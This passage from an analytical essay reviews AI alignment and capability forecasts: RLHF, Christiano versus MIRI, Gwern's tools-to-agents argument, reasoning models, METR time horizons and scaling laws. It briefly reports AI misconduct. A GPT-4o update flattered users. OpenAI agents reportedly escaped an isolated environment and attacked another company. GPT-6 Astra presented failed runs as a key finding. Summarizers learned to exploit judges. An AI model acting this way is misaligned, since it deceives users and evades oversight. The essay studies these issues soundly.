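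A model trained only to maximize predicted approval can drift into nonsense that scores well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained on r − β log(π/ρ), where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the new model gives to a piece of text, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave to it. β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If β is 0.1 and the new model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain sentence, the sentence loses about 0.7 points.

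The method can go wrong, as it did with summaries. After 60,000 judgments, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. People preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to the article's first three sentences. Copying is an easy way to avoid errors, and some judges seem to have looked for copied sentences as a quick check of accuracy. Their judgments rewarded copying, which was not quite what the researchers wanted.

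*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) repeated the same cycle of human comparisons and training in batches, on summaries of Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method from single tasks to whatever OpenAI's customers typed. With the help of forty contractors, they built InstructGPT in three stages. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers, using about 13,000 prompts. They then trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, and finally trained the language model against that reward model on 31,000 more.

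The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size about 85 percent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarizing, where answers should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues had fitted the model to the preferences of particular contractors and researchers, and did not claim to have captured human values in general.

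InstructGPT resembles Arthur in that a person judges each answer directly, without waiting to see its effects in the world. The resemblance is partial, because training made InstructGPT more likely to give highly rated answers, but it does not list possible answers and estimate a rating for each.

### Training for alignment in 2025–2026

The largest companies still train models on feedback about their behavior, but much of the standard for that behavior now comes from long written documents. According to *SpecEval* (2025), Anthropic trains its Claude models against a "constitution" of principles, and OpenAI maintains a detailed "model spec" that covers topics from extremist content to how much empathy a model should express. *SpecEval* also found significant gaps between these documents and how models behave. Its examples include an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that became known for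 flattering users. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei had warned in 2018 that a system trained to maximize users' reported satisfaction might manipulate them into giving high ratings.

Alignment work now begins before the feedback stage. OpenAI attributed the better behavior of GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, to changes in training that ranged from the choice of pretraining text to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. AI systems also do part of the checking. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model so far on an automated behavioral audit, with especially high scores for following its constitution. Models do not always endorse what they are trained on. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 criticized its constitution's rule that it must obey certain hard limits even when it considers them unethical.

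Approval-direction has returned in a research method called MONA. Its co-developer David Lindner told AXRP (2025) that the system gets two rewards at each step. One is for concrete results and is often zero until the task is finished. The other depends on how sensible the step looks to an overseer who considers its long-term effects. A system trained this way has less to gain from a strange early step that pays off only later, since the overseer would have to approve of the step when the system takes it.

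### MIRI's objection

Some MIRI researchers thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. They believed people would have to understand intelligence far more deeply before they could build a safe system, and would be in serious trouble if AGI came first. Christiano replied in the 2016 essay that it is very hard to show a problem has no solution, because the proof has to rule out every method anyone might think of. He added that if the pessimists were right, this was worth establishing, because humanity would then have to rely on agreements not to build such systems, and AI researchers would want strong evidence before accepting them.

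Yudkowsky made the case in detail in March 2018, in a critique that MIRI published as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, with Christiano's replies inserted. He argued that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning. For example, thousands of kind people might each work for one day, pass notes to one another and never see the whole project. Together they might carry out a calculation that designs a new kind of AI, using mathematics that none of them could learn in a day. If none of them understood the design, they could not tell whether it was dangerous, and their kindness would have no effect on it.

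Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. He thought specific pressures in how a system searches for solutions make it dangerous, so he planned to start with weak agents that lack these pressures and combine them without adding any. The plan depends on people being able to split difficult thinking into pieces they understand. He proposed finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and testing them.

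Yudkowsky's other main argument was that imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. A human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. He granted that a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, which was what excited him about the proposal. But he thought an AI able to copy a person exactly would have to be a superintelligence already, so its makers would need to have made it safe by some other means. A rougher copy might deceive any human judge and still do harm that no human could detect. He gave the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes, as requested, while using the computer's memory chips to send out phone signals. A test can easily confirm that the program solves the cubes, but not that it does nothing else.

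Christiano said he had never relied on perfect imitation. He hoped that a smarter overseer, made by amplification, could look inside the weaker model and recognize the hidden purpose. He also hoped that other methods could find the situations in which a model was likely to behave badly. He called both problems hard and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. He thought that most of these difficulties would also affect MIRI's research, unless MIRI planned to avoid large-scale machine learning altogether. In that case it would have to beat Google to AGI without the most powerful methods available.

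Christiano's last point has held up, since no group has built a general system without large-scale machine learning. The argument about safety is unresolved. Language models showed that a machine can imitate human writing roughly but usefully long before it is superintelligent, which makes Yudkowsky's first obstacle seem less serious. But Yudkowsky had said that rough imitation offers no protection against harms people cannot see, and a well-behaved chatbot is little evidence against that. Companies also did not build their main models by repeated amplification, so nobody has tested whether it preserves good intentions in highly capable systems.

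### How the essay compares with what happened

Christiano was right that general systems could come before a new theory of intelligence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the product of years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Important inventions did come after 2016, above all the transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all language models. The essay had listed network design among the details that might change, so the transformer does not refute it. But this also shows that the essay's definition of prosaic AGI was loose enough for critics and supporters to disagree about which inventions count as fundamentally new.

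The date is harder to judge, since the first ten years ended only in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent, far more than most people could, on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. But Anthropic judged in 2026 that its Claude Fable 5.1 was still much worse at AI research than the company's own researchers and engineers. Either way, Christiano deserves only moderate credit for the probability, because "more than 10 percent" would have been consistent with almost any outcome. A forecast of 70 percent would have been much riskier.

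His advice to start early held up better. The 2017 experiments used small networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. Five years later, OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a very different network and a different reinforcement learning algorithm but, as in 2017, fitted a reward model to human comparisons. This matched his earlier claim that alignment research depended only weakly on the details of future systems.

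The essay left out text prediction. The prosaic system Christiano imagined in 2016 was a reinforcement learner that mastered games with superhuman flexibility. GPT-3's breadth came instead from predicting human-written text. Human feedback came afterward and mostly changed how the model used what it had already learned. InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although its feedback data contained very little of either. By 2018 Christiano and his co-authors had noticed that amplification on realistic tasks might need a high-quality language model to predict what the human would do, but they mentioned it only as a component of the method.

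He was more accurate about superhuman performance, since companies later used reinforcement learning to take language models well beyond imitation. Nobody has built the profit-maximizing company he described, so his warning about it remains untested.

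## Gwern Branwen's counter-forecast that tools would become agents (2016)

Karnofsky had expected people to keep powerful AI as a tool that works out answers and leaves people to act on them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, argued that competition would prevent this. Gwern's economic reason was that an agent is worth more because it does not have to wait for a person. The technical reason was that an agent will also be more intelligent, because a system that chooses what to compute, look up and learn from gets better even at answering questions.

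Gwern has kept revising the essay, so parts of it cannot count as forecasts. A passage about YouTube's recommendations dates from 2019 or later, and a remark about GPT-3's skill at imitating agents dates from 2020 or later. A footnote about OpenAI's difficulty in getting good human ratings mentions GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Neither of the essay's main arguments depends on these additions.

A post with a similar title, *Tools want to become agents*, argues instead that a tool searching for the best way to use its owner's resources may find that the most useful resource is the tool itself, and so recommend a plan in which it acts as an agent. Gwern's argument is about what buyers and engineers will choose, so it doesn't depend on the tool recommending anything.

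### The cost of waiting for a person

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about what happens when only one part of a process gets faster. If that part takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Gwern applied the law to a program that trades under human supervision. If the human accounts for half of the delay, the program's share, p, is 0.5. Even if the program's calculations took no time, p/s would fall to zero and S would be 1/0.5 = 2, so the system could run at most twice as fast as it does now while the human stays.

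This limit becomes more expensive as the software improves. Suppose the program and the person each start out needing ten seconds per trade:

| Program's time | Person's time | Speed compared with the start | Further gain from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 1× | 2× |
| 1 second | 10 seconds | 1.8× | 11× |
| 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds | 1.98× | 101× |

At first, a firm that removed the person would only double its speed. Once the program needed only a tenth of a second, the firm would trade about a hundred times as fast, and it might accept somewhat worse decisions in return. Gwern therefore expected companies to replace people even with AIs that were inferior in many other respects. He also saw that this could lead to large losses. In 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent out a flood of unintended orders and lost more than $400 million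 in under an hour. Gwern was not surprised that nobody stopped it in time, since no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people in the loop.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters left most of the play to several programs and picked among their suggestions. By Gwern's account, from around 2007 human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click, and people limited themselves to preparing openings. He expected supervisors in other fields to lose their skills too, like drivers who follow GPS directions without thinking.

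Amdahl's law applies fully only where a person has to approve each step before the next can begin. The hospital manager who wanted shorter waits chooses one plan a year, so she gains almost nothing by removing herself. Even a trading firm can keep some control without approving every order, by inspecting one trade in a thousand or setting limits within which the program trades freely. The law gives a good reason to expect fewer checks per decision, but it does not show that people will give up control altogether.

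Gwern also expected buyers to prefer agents to tools unless the agents were considerably worse. A driver, for example, wants to be at the destination, and good directions are only a substitute. He admitted that regulation, rare disasters and the fear of hacking could slow the adoption of agents.

His later evidence from YouTube suggests why buyers might want agents even where waiting for human decisions was not a problem. YouTube switched from predicting which video a user would watch next to reinforcement learning, which could account for how a recommendation affected everything the user did afterward. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said the system could "lead the users toward a different state". YouTube benefited from influencing its users, which Karnofsky's tool was supposed to have no reason to do.

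### Choosing what to compute and what to learn from

Most of the essay is about intelligence. Gwern began from the fact that some data are far more informative than others. Suppose a laboratory wants to know at what temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, an alloy cracks. If it tests 500 degrees, then the middle of whichever half remains, and so on, ten tests narrow the answer to about one degree, because 2^10 is 1,024. If it tests temperatures at random, it needs on the order of a thousand tests. For problems like this, the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε if they are random, but only as log(1/ε) if they are well chosen. Gwern cited this scaling result for a toy problem, and put the possible gains in the design of ordinary experiments at 50 percent or more.

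A system that acts can also reach situations missing from its data. AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, first learned to predict the moves in a database of human games. Playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman strength, partly because it tried positions that no human game contained. Gwern noted that Go programs trained only on human games can struggle badly against some very bad strategies, because good players never use them and the program has never seen the right reply. A robot arm is an even harder case. Millions of random arm movements may not include a single successful grip, so a system that only studies recordings of them has nothing to learn from. A system that can try its best guess, see how close it came and try again will improve.

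The same reasoning applies within a single calculation. A network can learn which parts of an image to focus on, when to consult a database, and how long to work on a problem. Gwern called the last "adaptive computation". Engineers give the network a small penalty for each extra step, so it learns to take more steps on hard questions than on easy ones. He extended the idea to training and design, where algorithms choose the next examples, the size of each adjustment, and the layout of the network.

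These examples support the claim that good choices save effort. They are weaker support for the claim that tools will become agents, because the system that makes the choices may not be the finished product. For example, a search program can try ten thousand network designs and produce an image classifier that only labels photographs. Attention is even weaker evidence. GPT-3 uses it at every layer to weigh the words it has read, but as a fixed part of the calculation that predicts the next word. If using attention makes GPT-3 an agent, then almost every modern AI is an agent and Gwern's forecast could hardly have been wrong.

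He applied the same broad usage to Karnofsky's favorite example, Google Maps. Google continually tests changes to it on users and keeps those that increase traffic and advertising revenue. Drivers who follow the directions also alter the road traffic that the program then measures. Gwern concluded that Google Maps had become a "secret agent" with a hidden reward. This is a fair objection to Karnofsky's claim that the software maximizes nothing. But Google's engineers and managers do most of the maximizing, and the program would not continue it if they stopped running the tests.

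### Are agents a superset of tools?

Gwern also offered what he called a trivial proof. An agent can decline to do anything except communicate, and then it behaves as a tool. Every tool is therefore a special case of an agent. Where actions do not help, the agent does as well as the tool, and where they do help, it does better. In symbols, if the set of tools T lies inside the set of agents A, and V(x) is how well system x performs, then

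max V(x) over A ≥ max V(x) over T

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and a laboratory gets whatever its training run produces. Gwern himself stated two of the conditions for an agent to do better: it needs enough data to learn when not to act, and it must look far enough ahead to benefit from its experiments. He also admitted that agents are harder to build, may need far more computation to train, and can use up data learning to handle their extra freedom. He expected the comparison to increasingly favor agents as computers and datasets grew. This is plausible in the long run, but the tool may still be better in a given year on a fixed budget.

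V also has to include everything that matters to the owner, and the proof is silent about harm. Suppose a tool earns $90 per task and an agent earns $95, but once in 10,000 tasks the agent does something that costs $100,000. The expected loss is $10 per task, so the agent is really worth $85. A perfect agent would recognize the dangerous case and hold back. But developers who test the agent on 1,000 tasks have about a 90 percent chance of never seeing the accident, so neither they nor the agent may learn to avoid it. The risk is real: in 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment and attacked another company over several days, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

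### Predictors came first

For several years after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the most general AI systems were text predictors. GPT-3 learned from a fixed collection of text, without choosing its examples or running experiments. Even after human feedback turned such models into chatbots, they answered a question and then stopped.

Gwern's essay argued that a tool AI cannot improve itself on its own, and that gathering more data for it probably won't help much because most of the new data will resemble the old. That gave little reason to expect what happened when OpenAI gave a predictor much more data and a much larger network. The predictor learned to translate, summarize and write simple programs.

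One reason is that a model learns more from reading text than from being rewarded for solving problems. A model that reads a thousand words can be corrected on every one of them, while a model rewarded for solving a problem may get a single number after writing a thousand words. At the start of training, before it can write a sentence, it will never get the reward. Gwern had described this same difficulty with the robot arm, but he used it to argue that a learner must be able to act. Language models could instead learn from the enormous number of successful attempts that people had already written down.

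In a later addition, Gwern observed that GPT-3 could play the part of an agent although it had only learned to predict text. He counted imitation as a form of reinforcement learning from recorded examples. Much of the text on the internet records people pursuing goals, which helps explain why companies could turn predictors into agents so quickly. But this is a weaker defense of his forecast, because the dispute was about whether a system that only predicts could become so capable.

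### Reinforcement learning and reasoning models

Reinforcement learning became much more important in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a language model it had trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI tested o1 and its earlier model GPT-4o on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students. It reported that, with one attempt at each problem, GPT-4o solved an average of 12 percent and o1 solved 74 percent.

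OpenAI published few details of its method. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, explained its own in January 2025, and its experiment with a model called R1-Zero was a cleaner test. DeepSeek started from a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and gave it no human examples of reasoning. The model attempted problems whose answers a program could check, and earned rewards for correct answers and for using the required format. Its score on the same exam rose from about 16 percent to 71 percent.

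The training compares several answers to the same problem. Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are correct. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training makes the reasoning behind the correct answers more likely and the reasoning behind the wrong ones less likely, without anyone having to mark which steps were good. Over the course of training, R1-Zero also began to write much longer answers, using the extra length to check its work and try other approaches.

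This is the best evidence for Gwern's argument about intelligence. The model became much better at the exam when training rewarded it for choosing its own steps and deciding how long to continue, even though an exam should have been ideal for Karnofsky's tool. Exam questions have fixed answers and require no action in the world. But the training also depended on the base model already solving some problems, as its 16 percent score shows it could. Otherwise every answer would have earned zero, and the model would have learned nothing from comparing them.

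*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested how much the model can do without these extra steps by having it answer without writing out any reasoning (a "chain of thought", or CoT). It had about an even chance of solving problems that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, although the true figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. That is far less than the working week the best models reach when they can reason and use tools, though the two tests use different tasks. It is also much more than the same researchers had expected. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028. Answers without written reasoning are improving too, but reinforcement learning also shaped GPT-6 Astra, so the test cannot show how much of the improvement came from prediction alone.

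### From chatbots to agents for sale

Companies were soon marketing the same models as workers. OpenAI advertises that GPT-6 Astra can fill out online forms, update customer records, organize a calendar, and install and test software on its own. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it scores 72.6 percent and takes roughly 40 minutes per task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. The first result in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's announcement of its November 2026 models, is from Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work.

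In a much longer project, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. According to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (copies working on parts of the job) for eight days. The resulting system started up on a laptop and had its own windows, drivers and login screen. This illustrates the economic argument well, because the project would have taken years if a person had needed to approve each of the subagents' steps.

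Users have begun to treat their own time as the scarce resource. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the writer of the newsletter One Useful Thing told the model to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments are planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Much as Gwern predicted, the user asked for money rather than advice on how to earn it.

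Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research organization Epoch AI, reported an estimate that nearly two billion agents could soon exist. That figure is an upper bound and assumes that the agents run on cheap models.

### How much the agents can do

METR calls its measure of task length the "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the human working time at which an agent is likely to succeed half the time. METR gives both people and agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

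P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent with that horizon does not have an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

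By Lee's figures, the horizon was about 30 seconds for the model behind the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. *METR Time Horizons* calculated that growth had sped up from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year. It linked this to the rising share of computing power that companies used for reinforcement learning, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that share was large.

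The tenfold rise from GPT-4 to o1 probably overstates what reinforcement learning did. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A model that improves slightly can therefore pass through this range, which makes a rise from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 lies in the easy range, while the later gains fall outside it and so are better evidence of real progress.

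The highest measurements are also uncertain. In May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and the models did worse on the open-ended ones. Newsroom America connected this with reinforcement learning, which has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The method is hard to apply to tasks like choosing a new research direction, where success is vague or takes years to show. Gwern had written that every sufficiently hard problem becomes a reinforcement learning problem, but nobody yet has a good reward for many hard problems.

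Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested the models on the work of Epoch AI's own employees, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards they would apply to a colleague. In October the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and the graders would have sent all of their work back for revision. In one case GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In November Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two newer ones in the title, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

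Results on freelance work are similar but have changed faster. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often agents complete paid projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, at least as well as the professional who originally did them. When the test came out, the best agent did so on 2.5 percent of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.8.

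Amdahl's law helps explain why such capable agents have not yet replaced more people. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to write a report, and an agent drafts it in six minutes but leaves four hours of checking and repairs. The analyst now works about 2.4 times as fast. A faster agent would hardly help, but a more reliable one would, because the analyst could stop checking its work. Epoch has reached that point with basic charts. Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try, so Hong and colleagues dropped the task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it. Elsewhere, companies remain cautious about handing over control, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* in the newsletter Faster, Please!

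### The destination, the order and the mechanism

Gwern was right that tools would become agents. The leading companies openly turned systems that only answered questions into agents, for the commercial reasons he gave. People still check much of the agents' work, but he had allowed for this by making an exception for agents that are considerably worse. His forecast does not require these agents to have goals of their own, a separate question that Shah took up two years later.

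He was much less right about the order of events. The essay has no timetable, and its title implies that tools exist before they become agents. But it describes systems trained only on recorded data as brittle, and "dumb" outside routine use. Someone who trusted it in 2016 would have expected, as Christiano did, that the first general AI would be a reinforcement learner that explored and acted. They would have had little reason to expect that for several years the most general system in the world would be a predictor that responded only when prompted.

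Gwern was partly right about the mechanism. Models did improve by deciding how long to think and by using search engines, files and other software, all of which he had discussed as kinds of action. But instead of having agents learn everything through action, companies first trained a predictor on human writing and then improved it with reinforcement learning, and they still use both stages. In the current version of the essay, Gwern remarks that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. This fits the history very well, but he has revised the essay so often that an undated remark deserves little credit as a forecast.

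### Scientist AI

Agents have succeeded, but some researchers still doubt that people should build them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would form theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect its uncertainty.

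Bengio and his colleagues take more precautions against hidden agency than Karnofsky did. The training objective would not depend on how the system's answers affect the real world, so the system could not earn a better score by changing events. They also suggest limiting the system to counterfactual questions, which ask what would happen under conditions that may not hold. Suppose a regulator asks whether a bank will fail. If the system predicts that it will and the public finds out, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. A system rewarded for accuracy could learn to exploit this. If the regulator instead asks whether the bank would fail if nobody saw the answer, causing a panic would not improve the system's score.

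Under the proposal, scientists could consult the system in their research, and AI researchers could use it to help design more intelligent systems safely. It could also act as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent carried out an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and other software would block it if the estimate exceeded a set limit, such as one in a million.

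The guardrail answers part of the economic argument well, because a machine can check an action far faster than a person can. But the guarded system is still an agent, and the checker has to be capable enough to recognize a dangerous plan. The argument about intelligence is harder to answer. A system that never acts can't learn from the kind of practice that took AlphaGo beyond human play. It could recommend experiments for people to perform, but the time they took would limit how fast it learned, so Amdahl's law would apply again.

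No one has publicly shown that a Scientist AI can match the leading agents at science, programming or any other valuable work. Gwern's argument does not prove that it can't compete, because a non-agentic system might be good enough for many purposes, and customers or governments might pay extra for safety. Bengio and his colleagues would need it to stay good enough while companies selling agents improve them every few months.

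## The expectation that scale would be enough (2017–2019)

When Christiano argued in 2016 that existing methods might be enough, his evidence was little more than a general impression of how learning algorithms improve with more data and computation. Over the next three years, researchers at Baidu and OpenAI measured parts of this relationship. Richard Sutton and Dario Amodei went further and argued that scale mattered more than clever ideas.

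### Predictable returns to data and size

Researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu set out to measure how fast a system's mistakes decline as its training data grow. Hestness and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on larger and larger portions of existing datasets in four fields: translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four, once there was enough data to do better than guessing, the error followed a power law:

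ε(m) = α m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, α sets the overall level of error, and β is a negative number that determines how steeply the error falls. Ten times the data multiplies the error by 10^β, whether the researchers start with a thousand examples or a billion. For speech, β was about −0.3, so ten times the data cut the error in half. For language modeling, β was about −0.07, so the cut was only 15 percent. The improvements were very regular, but smaller than most earlier theory had predicted, which put β at −0.5 or −1, meaning cuts of 68 or 90 percent.

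Hestness and colleagues also found that a better network design lowered the whole curve but left β unchanged, so improving the design seemed to bring a one-time gain, while more data kept helping. But according to *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), their work showed that the power law existed without giving a way to predict how well a particular model would do.

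Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, filled much of that gap at OpenAI. They measured a model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. The model gives some probability p to the word (or piece of a word) that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln(p) over the whole text. With enough data and training, the loss depended on the number of parameters, N, as

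L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant. Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84, so the loss falls by about 16 percent. Suppose a small model has a loss of 3:

| Parameters | Loss | Typical probability given to the right word |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 5% |
| 10× | 2.52 | 8% |
| 100× | 2.11 | 12% |
| 1,000× | 1.78 | 17% |

The improvement never stops in this formula, but it becomes expensive. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

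A bigger model also needs more to read. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) gives the version of the formula that includes D, the amount of training text:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

If a laboratory keeps D fixed and greatly increases N, the first term approaches zero and the loss levels off at (D_c/D)^(α_D). Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much text. The formula holds only while the network design and the kind of text stay the same. Within those limits, a laboratory could train a few small models, fit the formula to their results, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

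The Baidu group could not explain why the exponents had the values they did. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the exponent for data from two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between two words fades as they get farther apart, and how quickly uncertainty about the next word falls as the model gets more of the preceding text. Their predictions closely matched the measured curves for two kinds of model on two small datasets, which suggests that much of the curves' steepness comes from language itself.

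### Three hundred thousand times the computation

Predictable returns matter only if somebody pays for the computation. *AI and compute* (2018), an analysis by OpenAI, found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold, while doubling every two years, the traditional pace for computer chips, would have given only a sevenfold increase. OpenAI concluded that people should prepare for systems with abilities far beyond those of the time, in case the trend continued. It also named new algorithms and data as the other drivers of progress, and acknowledged that massive computation sometimes only exposes the faults of current algorithms.

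A doubling every 3.4 months is about an elevenfold increase each year. Within two months, Carey (2018) replied in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. He was right that the trend would not last. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite a later estimate that computation for notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of about 1,200, compared with 200,000 at the earlier rate. Anyone who expected the 2018 pace to last greatly overestimated the growth in computation, but general systems arrived with far less computation than that pace implied.

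### Sutton's history and Amodei's memo

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the historical argument in a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson", in March 2019. He wrote that seventy years of AI research had repeatedly shown that general methods that use more computation work best in the end, by a large margin. The computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program in a human understanding of chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods also overtook programs built on expert knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

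Sutton attributed this to computation getting steadily cheaper. He argued that building in human knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but later stops helping and can get in the way of methods that improve with more computing power. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

A few chosen successes cannot establish a law, and the essay leaves out methods that received a lot of computation and still failed. Its claim is also weaker than its reputation suggests, because a reader could accept the whole essay and still think that nobody had yet found the right general method to scale. Sutton himself seems to hold this view, since he said in 2025 that language models were probably a dead end because they learn from human writing instead of from their own experience.

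Amodei made the stronger claim that the necessary ingredients already existed. In 2017, while at OpenAI, he wrote an internal memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". As he described it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2026 interview, the memo said that clever techniques matter little and listed about seven things that do matter. They included the amount of computation, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, and an objective that keeps working at any scale. The rest were ways to keep the calculation numerically stable so that a large network trains smoothly.

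Amodei recalled this nine years later, as the head of a company that scaling made very valuable, so his account is weaker evidence than a 2017 publication would be. But he did not claim to have foreseen chatbots. He said the memo was not about language models in particular, and that predicting text was only one objective that could scale. Another was rewarding a system for reaching a goal.

### Most of the computation went to agents

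The researchers who expected scale to be enough were mostly scaling agents. The largest training run in OpenAI's 2018 analysis was AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. OpenAI's charter, published a month before the analysis, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sutton ended his essay by calling for agents that can make discoveries as people do.

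OpenAI's most expensive project of the period was OpenAI Five, a team of five networks that played the video game Dota 2. A game lasts about 45 minutes and requires thousands of decisions, many of which bring results only much later. The networks learned by playing about 180 years of games against themselves every day. In June 2018 the project's researchers wrote that they, like most of their field, had expected such long games to require fundamentally new advances, but that existing algorithms had done much better than expected when run at sufficient scale. In April 2019 the system beat the world champions.

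OpenAI used several hundred times as much computation to train OpenAI Five, a game-playing agent, as it used to train GPT, its first large text predictor and the ancestor of ChatGPT. By the company's own figures, OpenAI Five took about 770 petaflop/s-days, while GPT took about one in 2018. A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a whole day.

DeepMind made a similar bet with AlphaStar, which reached the top level of human players at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games and then improved by reinforcement learning. It could only play StarCraft, but this order of training was a good one, and companies later trained language models in a similar way, first on human writing and then with rewards.

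Someone who trusted the scaling researchers in 2018 would have been right to expect large gains from existing methods, but would probably have expected the first general system to come from game-playing AI. Believing in scale did not imply any view on whether the resulting system would pursue goals.

### Marcus's case for new ideas

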